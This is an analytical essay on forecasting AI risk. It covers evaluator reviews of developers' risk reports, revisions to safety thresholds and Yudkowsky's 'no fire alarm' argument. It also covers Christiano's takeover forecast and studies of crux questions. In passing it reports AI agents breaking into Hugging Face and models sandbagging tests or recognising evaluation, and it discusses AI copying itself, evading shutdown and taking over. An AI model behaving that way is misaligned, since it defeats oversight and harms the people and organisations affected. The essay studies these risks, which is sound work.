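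The results also show that a test can give little warning. One OpenAI model failed every time and a later one succeeded every time, so a test of this difficulty never produced an intermediate score. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

### What a low reading is worth

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined several times whether Anthropic's assessments would detect a danger. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models (models with aims their developers didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less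 weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment gives a low-risk result for 95% of safe models. If the assessment misses only 10% of dangerous models, a low-risk result reduces the reviewer's estimate to under 3%. If it misses 70% of them, the estimate falls only to about 16%. Anthropic and METR don't know the real miss rate. METR (2026) raised a similar doubt in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because models may recognise when they are being tested.

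Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges much of this. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that relevant abilities "change suddenly with scale". The list is honest, but readers can't tell from it how much to discount the report's conclusion.

METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited, an argument that will also stop working as models improve. It holds only while tests can establish a limit, and they are starting to fail to do so. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread instructions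 and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. Once that argument fails, the case for low risk will have to rest on the safeguards and alignment evidence that METR found less convincing.

The threshold for automated research has already had this problem. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had mastered most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its description of the risk as "very low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, in which case the threshold didn't trigger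 when it should have.

Outsiders can't easily settle that question. METR had extensive access to private data for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research are valuable and could be dangerous, but readers have to trust METR's summary. The October review used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

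### Rewriting the thresholds

All three companies revise their policies often. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Their general defence is good. They wrote the first policies before any model was close to the thresholds, so some thresholds were bound to be wrong, and keeping a bad one would mean restricting harmless models or missing dangerous ones. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as finding its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

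Google DeepMind rewrote its thresholds on September 22, 2025, and said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). On April 17, 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which the analysis of version 3.1 describes as an improvement. An additional level gives the company more chances to find that a model has reached one, so it is hard to see this change as a way to avoid the thresholds.

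OpenAI's revision of April 15, 2025 is harder to judge. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave two reasons for it, a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance on how to evaluate them. The Decoder reported that the company put some dangers in a separate research category because it didn't yet understand them well or have good enough tests. One of these was sandbagging, in which a model holds back on a test. It makes sense not to set a threshold that nobody can measure, but a model that sandbags could also avoid triggering every other threshold. How far a low score in the tracked categories can be trusted therefore depends on the research on sandbagging.

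Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In the most disputed revision, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a list of its own plans and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also began publishing regular risk reports, which it aims to have outsiders review, and safety goals that are "not hard commitments" but against which it will grade itself.

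Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. But it promises to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

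By the checklist for revised tests, this change has one clear point in its favour, because Anthropic announced it before any result had forced a pause. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise as the promise was becoming more likely to matter. The change came from a judgment about competitors, not from learning more about what models can do. That judgment may be correct but is difficult to test. OpenAI's pause in August shows that a leading company can hold back a major training run by itself, at least for a time, but not that it could do so for long without falling behind.

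The revision also made it harder to judge Anthropic's safeguards from its conduct. Under the old promise, if Anthropic kept training more capable models, outsiders could infer that it believed its safeguards were adequate or that it was breaking its word. Under the new policy, it could keep training because its safeguards were adequate or because its competitors hadn't stopped. Outsiders now have to rely on the risk reports to tell which reason applies, and METR found the evidence in those reports too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

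Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August, just after finding that Astra might be Critical. This gave OpenAI an obvious opportunity to move the goalpost by raising the Critical threshold until Astra no longer met it. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, which is good evidence that it didn't. OpenAI could more easily weaken its promised response to a Critical rating without anyone noticing, because it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and its own leaders judge what is sufficient. It could make that judgment easier to check by stating, before the next model reaches Critical, how often outside testers would have to get past the safeguards for it to delay a release.

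## The argument that no event will bring agreement that AGI is near

Outside testers supported OpenAI's Critical rating for its Astra models, but researchers and politicians still disagree about how near AGI is. Yudkowsky predicted such disagreement in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, where he argued that no event before AGI was built would make everyone accept that it was close. He was answering people who thought work on AI safety could wait for a clear sign.

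### The smoke-filled room

The essay's title comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. The researchers piped smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported the smoke only 10% of the time.

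If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. That is the rate expected if each student independently had about a 15% chance of reporting it, which is close to the 10% for students sitting with actors. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

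Yudkowsky blames embarrassment. No student wants to look panicky, so each tries to seem calm while checking on the others, who are doing the same. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. He thinks people ignore the smoke but act on the alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without looking foolish.

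### Why he expected no alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky argued that even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most other people learned about atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima.

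He thought AI researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. But they always work at the limit of their tools, so the work always feels hard. He estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The date of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, and an average researcher may not have heard of their ideas.

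When AI does something impressive, people can always say that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky accepted that this was largely true of chess. He thought AlphaGo's victory was better evidence of general progress, but he didn't know whether it meant that AGI was ten years away, and thought nobody else did either.

He also doubted that confident sceptics had worked out what their view implied. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot could not put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other said no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas. Models reached that score in 2019, within a year or so of the deadline.

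He concluded from this that the smoke "is always going to be arguable", and that the only unmistakable sign of AGI would be AGI itself.

### Whether the experiment carries over

Later research confirms that people can be slower to act when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which participants noticed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who were with others. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George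 Floyd* cites a study of security camera footage from three countries in which bystanders intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

These studies are about helping a victim, not judging whether a technology is dangerous. But they suggest that the presence of other people discourages action most when the danger is unclear. That supports Yudkowsky's argument as long as the evidence about AI is ambiguous, but would count against it if an incident made the danger obvious.

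It also matters why the students stayed. Latané and Darley's preferred explanation, slightly different from Yudkowsky's, was that people fail to recognise an ambiguous sign as dangerous when everyone around them looks relaxed. If Latané and Darley are right, better evidence should lead people to act. If embarrassment is the main cause, even people who are already convinced will wait until it is acceptable to act.

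The students in the smoky room had only a few minutes and little reason to talk. People have argued about AI for years, and they can publish papers, run surveys and make bets, so they have many more chances to find out that others are worried too. They also have reasons to stay calm that the students lacked, such as the money some of them make from AI.

### Whether the historical cases are typical

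Wright's and Fermi's doubts are memorable because their breakthroughs came so soon afterward. Experts have also been too optimistic, as Simon and Newell were when they forecast a computer-proved theorem within ten years.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often experts say "decades away" when it is true than when it is false. Suppose they say it 95% of the time when a breakthrough is decades off and 60% of the time when it is less than five years off. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is less than five years away should then lower that to about 21% on hearing an expert say "decades". The Wright and Fermi cases show that the second percentage should be above zero, but two cases can't show what it should be. Expert doubt is therefore still evidence that AGI is far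 away, though weak evidence.

As Yudkowsky noted, Fermi had changed his mind well before his reactor worked, because by then he knew how to build it. Outsiders were surprised because the project was secret. AI companies also keep secrets, but their employees and board members say publicly what they expect, and some now expect AGI very soon.

### Concern without an alarm

Grace (2021) agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he had misunderstood fire alarms. In one filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed even though an alarm was ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that alarms mostly help by waking people or alerting those who haven't noticed the fire. They also work in places like schools and student housing, where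 someone in authority will make everyone leave.

She argues that people usually respond to danger gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and concern grows or fades as people report what they find. Scientists were already worried that certain chemicals were damaging the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory in 1976, and bans on those chemicals followed. Concern about experiments with recombinant DNA also started with a few people and spread despite opposition from other scientists.

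Grace's examples have a selection problem too, since they are mostly dangers that people did act on. People also had years to respond to the depletion of the ozone layer. If AI improves much faster than governments can act, a gradual response could work as she describes and still be too late.

Opinion about AGI has moved without an agreed alarm. In the survey that Yudkowsky cited in 2017, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. By 2023 the forecast had fallen to 24 years. More than half of that drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT was released between them. ChatGPT did not convince everyone, but it may have come closer to being an alarm than Yudkowsky expected any event to.

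### Warning shots

Some people who worry about AI put their hopes in a "warning shot", an incident that does real harm but leaves people able to learn from it. The best candidate so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

Politicians reacted quickly. By July 23, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

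There was no agreement on what the OpenAI cyber incident meant. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, was already describing a dispute over how serious it had been on the day Baeza Garcia reported the bill. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. But *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators were divided over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

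The evidence that AGI was near was open to dispute, as Yudkowsky predicted, but people responded to it anyway. A deadlier AI incident might bring more agreement, though the history of nuclear power gives reason for doubt. Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl and Germany did after Fukushima, but France kept most of its reactors. An AI accident could also lead to laws against that kind of accident without persuading anyone that AGI is near.

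### What would count as an alarm

Yudkowsky said there would be no sign "that everyone knows and agrees on". Taken literally, that standard is too strict to be useful, since people don't all agree even when a real fire alarm is ringing. A fair test must require less than universal agreement and specify a date. The tests below are only examples.

| Possible alarm | What would have to happen by the end of 2027 | Position in early December 2026 |
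|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | In a survey of at least 1,000 AI researchers, 80% say machines will probably do every task better and more cheaply than people within five years | A long way off in 2023, when the combined forecast was 2047 |
| Binding law | The US Congress limits the training of the most capable models and gives the approach of AGI as a reason | Bills proposed, none passed |
| Joint government statement | The US and China declare together that AGI may be less than five years away | Talks on AI, but no such statement |

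Earlier public warnings would not have passed these tests. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That May, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Both documents warned of danger without giving a date for AGI. The US elections of November 2026 are also hard to count as agreement that AGI is near. AI was an issue, but someone can vote for strict rules on AI because of jobs or electricity bills while believing that AGI is a century away.

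### Whether the thesis can fail

Yudkowsky predicts that no event will ever bring agreement that AGI is near, so one such event before AGI would prove him wrong. But defenders of his essay have several ways to dismiss an apparent alarm. Yudkowsky wrote that any general panic would happen "by coincidence" and be based on terrible reasoning. If Congress passed a strict AI law next year, a defender could dismiss it as that kind of panic.

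The exception for "an actual running AGI" also makes the thesis harder to test. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang have already said that AGI is here. If agreement came in 2027, a defender who accepted their view could say it didn't count because AGI already existed. Anyone who uses the thesis should therefore say which definition of AGI they mean and whether existing models meet it.

A more specific claim in the essay has held up less well. Yudkowsky expected people to stay in roughly their 2017 state of uncertainty "until very near the end". Researchers' forecasts have since moved by decades, and legislators are holding hearings on rogue AI. Either he was wrong or AGI is very near, and the only way to tell which is to wait and see whether AGI arrives soon.

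### A warning with a three-year deadline

Grace suggested that a respected person's public statement could work more like a fire alarm than a technical achievement such as AlphaGo does, because the speaker takes responsibility for judging the danger. Paul Christiano made such a statement on November 9, 2026, two months after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. Many people might die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it, so people could still be alive to confirm that the prediction came true.

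Christiano's opening sentence gives a deadline but no probability. If "high" meant 5%, we would learn almost nothing from three uneventful years. But he went on to say that the risk was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. That fits with the coin flip, because a constant risk of about 21% a year gives a risk of about 50% over three years. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

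Suppose someone in November 2026 is evenly split between Christiano's view and that of a sceptic who puts the three-year risk at 1%. The table shows how much different results should lower their confidence in Christiano's view. Every row except the last assumes that development continues at full speed.

| Result | Christiano's probability that it would happen | Sceptic's probability | Confidence in Christiano's view afterwards |
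|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover by November 2029 | 50% | 99% | 34% |
| No superintelligence by November 2027 | 67% | 98% | 40% |
| No takeover by November 2027, with some precautions | 90% | 99.7% | 47% |

Three quiet years would be substantial evidence against Christiano's view, though far from a refutation. The absence of superintelligence after just one year would be nearly as informative. If governments do slow AI down, the coin flip no longer applies, and Christiano and his critics could each claim that a quiet 2029 had proved them right.

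Press reports make it harder to hold Christiano to what he said. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned a rough comparison into a figure. Wells's subtitle says that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim than a roughly even chance of a takeover in which many people might die. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can have a probability well below half. Anyone who grades his predictions in 2029 should use his own words.

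Christiano said that the field had recently seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". His statement would be stronger evidence if he had listed all of those things beforehand. He listed one of them, the olympiad gold medal, in 2022.

The lectures did not produce general agreement either. Field (2026) called them a "three-year alarm bell" in *'Sock puppets'*, but Christiano admitted in the interview that few people agreed with him that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better.

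### The weak and strong versions

People often use "no fire alarm" to mean two different claims. The weaker claim is that no single event will convince everyone that AGI is near. This is probably true, and the reactions to ChatGPT, the Hugging Face incident and Astra are all consistent with it. But the same could be said of most dangers, including some that people dealt with successfully, so it is not a reason for despair.

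The strong claim is that nothing will change people's minds in time. Forecasts, company policies and legislators' attention have all shifted since 2017, which is evidence that people do change their minds. Whether they have done so in time depends on when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is, so that part of the claim can't be falsified until it is too late for the answer to matter.

Yudkowsky's practical advice depends only on the weak claim that no event is certain to settle the argument. If that is true, a person who plans to act "once it's clear" may never act. He suggested imagining that everyone else shared your estimate of when AGI will arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If you would then act without hesitation, your reluctance comes from what others might think and not from uncertainty about AGI. Grace suggests building the missing alarm. Engineers chose how much smoke should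 set off a detector, and schools decided in advance that everyone would leave when it rang. A government or a company could likewise decide which AI event would trigger a response, and what the response would be, at a time when people can propose this without looking frightened.

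## Stating in advance what an indicator predicts

A government or company that wants its own AI alarm has to write down beforehand what will trigger it. Anyone who proposes an indicator can similarly pre-register it by recording, before the observation, what it predicts and how each result will change their view. Christiano did much of this in 2022 for the olympiad gold medal.

### The parts of an entry

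A worry such as "AI could soon slip out of our control" has no date, threshold or judge. In 2023, participants in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches how to make better predictions, turned a worry of this kind into a question about METR's evaluations of AI models. The table sets out the question as a complete entry with eight parts. The numbers come from a participant whom Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call Yael in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

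| Part | What it settles | Finished entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown |
| Threshold | How much is enough | All three abilities, in real-world conditions or tests that closely simulate them |
| Date | When the question closes | December 31, 2030 |
| Data source | Where the evidence comes from | Published research, official project reports or reliable news |
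| Judge | Who decides | METR or a project with similar aims, and a panel of experts if projects disagree |
| Probability | How likely the event is | 31.5% |
| View if it fires | What the person will then believe | 30.5% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 |
| View if it stays silent | What the person will believe instead | 19.4% chance |

The study counted human extinction as an existential catastrophe, along with a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years.

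Yael did not have to supply the last figure. She or he put the risk at 22.9% at the time, gave the METR finding a 31.5% chance, and said that it would raise the risk to 30.5%. Because the two possible later beliefs must average out to the present one, the researchers could calculate the rest:

(22.9 − 0.315 × 30.5) / 0.685 = 19.4

The same sum exposes careless entries. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, gives an event a 50% chance and says it would raise the risk to 60% has made a mistake, since half of 60% is 30%, which is more than the total risk they gave. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, as incoherent.

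The threshold is the weakest part of this entry. The question is whether models can do these things "effectively", and the evaluators set their own standard. James, a sceptic in the study, pointed out that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely". A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary argued that one criterion could be read in a way that makes it much harder to meet than the others for models that run on specialised hardware. A numerical threshold would help, such as success in at least 10 of 20 attempts on hardware named in advance. The choice of judge has worked better. METR was called ARC Evals when the researchers wrote the question, but they had allowed for "a project with similar objectives", so the name change caused no problem.

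Medicine and psychology have longer experience with pre-registration. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that, among large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome first. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that a journal had accepted before anyone knew the results. Registration made it harder to choose a success afterwards, but it did not make researchers keep to their plans. When Ben Goldacre's team compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registrations, it found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about. Someone therefore needs to check each registered prediction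 against the result. Registration also doesn't make a question worth asking, and finding questions that are has turned out to be the harder problem in forecasting AI risk.

### Two camps and eight weeks

The institute ran its study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work out together what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics about AI catastrophe, of whom nine were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two were experts. The other eleven were experts concerned about it. The institute found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

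In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither side persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, so the new study gave people far more time. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other camp. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute.

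The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention.

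Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, because by the end each camp could list most of the other's best arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum post did notice that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first point on that group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The researchers returned to the dispute in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

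### What a question is worth

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on each of the other 4. All but one of the questions would resolve by 2030.

They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. A question scores well if the person is unsure of the answer and would change their belief a lot on learning it. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore scores badly. For example, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first, but gave this only about a 0.2% chance.

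The calculation starts with a measure of how far a belief moves. If someone goes from probability p to probability q, the distance is:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the gain in logarithmic score that the person expects from replacing the old belief with the new one. Let C be the crux and U the ultimate question, which here is whether AI causes a catastrophe. Then:

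value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the distance between her old and new estimates is 0.0080 if she raises it and 0.0027 if she lowers it. Weighting these distances by 35% and 65% gives a value of about 0.0045.

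That number means little by itself, so the researchers compare it with the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the oracle's answer is worth 0.217, and Alice's question is worth about 2% as much. The concerned group's highest-ranked questions are worth about the same as Alice's. When the researchers instead took each participant's own best question, it was worth at least 5% as much as the oracle's answer for at least half of the concerned group, and more than 9% as much for at least half of the sceptics.

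The sceptics' low estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### Questions that moved one camp

The table gives the median answers to six of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't show any one person's answers and its numbers need not average out.

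| Question, due by 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if yes / if no) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
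| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

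Both camps would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The median sceptic would ignore it if alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what its developers intend, changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants reasoned that if people they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to justify it. They doubt that participants were simply deferring to those people.

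Faster US economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of powerful AI, had no value as an indicator for the median member of either camp. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and they did not consider 4% growth extraordinary.

The METR question did most to bring opponents together. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, and one of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of them. Yael's counterpart in the worked example is Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.20%, which left the two 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. A no would narrow it to 19.2. The researchers combined Blake's 15% chance of a yes with Yael's 31.5% to get about 22%, and reported an expected gap of 21.5 points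 afterwards. One of the best cruxes in the study would therefore close about 1.2 of the 22.7 points, or 5%. (Weighting the two gaps directly gives closer to 1 point. The published figure seems to come from the researchers' logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

Neither Blake nor Yael expects to move on average, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely a yes is. The gap will still average 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% is right, and about 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right. The convergence depends mostly on evaluators finding nothing alarming by the end of 2030. People like Yael have said they will worry less in that case, and an observer can hold them to that.

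### Asking experts which signs they would watch

For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute also interviewed 3 superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, one at a time, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers that branches at each event and shows how the estimated risk changes along each branch.

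The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They drafted several versions of a question and looked for cases in which each version might resolve yes or no for the wrong reason. One question began as a vague worry about AI systems depriving people of basic freedoms. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election or cutting off internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.

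Eight superforecasters, who all also took part in the adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, then around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. For comparison, they rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds were equally good). The interview questions due between 2050 and 2070 were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

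The popular questions were easy to beat, because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, not ones that predict extinction. The best of the popular questions was worth 0.28% as much as an oracle, and the Turing test bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor was worth 0.27%. Among the questions due in 2030, the one about basic freedoms scored highest, at 3.55%. One rater with a strong opinion raised its score considerably, although a separate group of concerned experts also ranked it first for that year. The study had eight raters, all of whom thought extinction very unlikely, so it is better evidence that interviews can find good questions than that these are the right ones.

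The interviews were also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for some of the work.

### Why the best questions barely move anyone

One explanation is that the camps disagree mainly about things that nobody can observe by 2030. Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. They differed over what would follow and how quickly. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe harm, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

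The questions may also have been poor. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median member of either camp. One participant objected that everything depended on who would judge the demonstrations. The interview study supports this explanation too, because it shows that the choice of question can make a large difference.

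Adversarial collaborations may encourage weak questions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness. It points out that researchers in such projects look for tests on which every theory makes a prediction, which can lead them to peripheral matters. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make a prediction about a test designed around its rival. Blake and Yael could agree on METR as a judge, but the finding would have little bearing on Blake's view.

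The answers were unreliable in places. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the figure was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. A disaster could show that AI is dangerous, or it could frighten governments into acting, and participants seem to have weighed these possibilities differently when they had more time. Forecasters also get little practice at conditional forecasts, which are harder to score than ordinary ones.

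These explanations lead to different expectations. If poor questions are to blame, someone should eventually write a much better one, and the institute has invited readers to try. If many people try and fail, the dispute is more likely to be about the distant future. We could also learn more from several modest questions together than from any one of them, but the adversarial collaboration asked about each separately, and their answers would probably overlap.

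One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded, more harshly, that if an argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. This is somewhat persuasive, since superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2%. But their records come mostly from political questions that resolved within two years. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so the superforecasters' estimate was ten years too late and the experts' was five.

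This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

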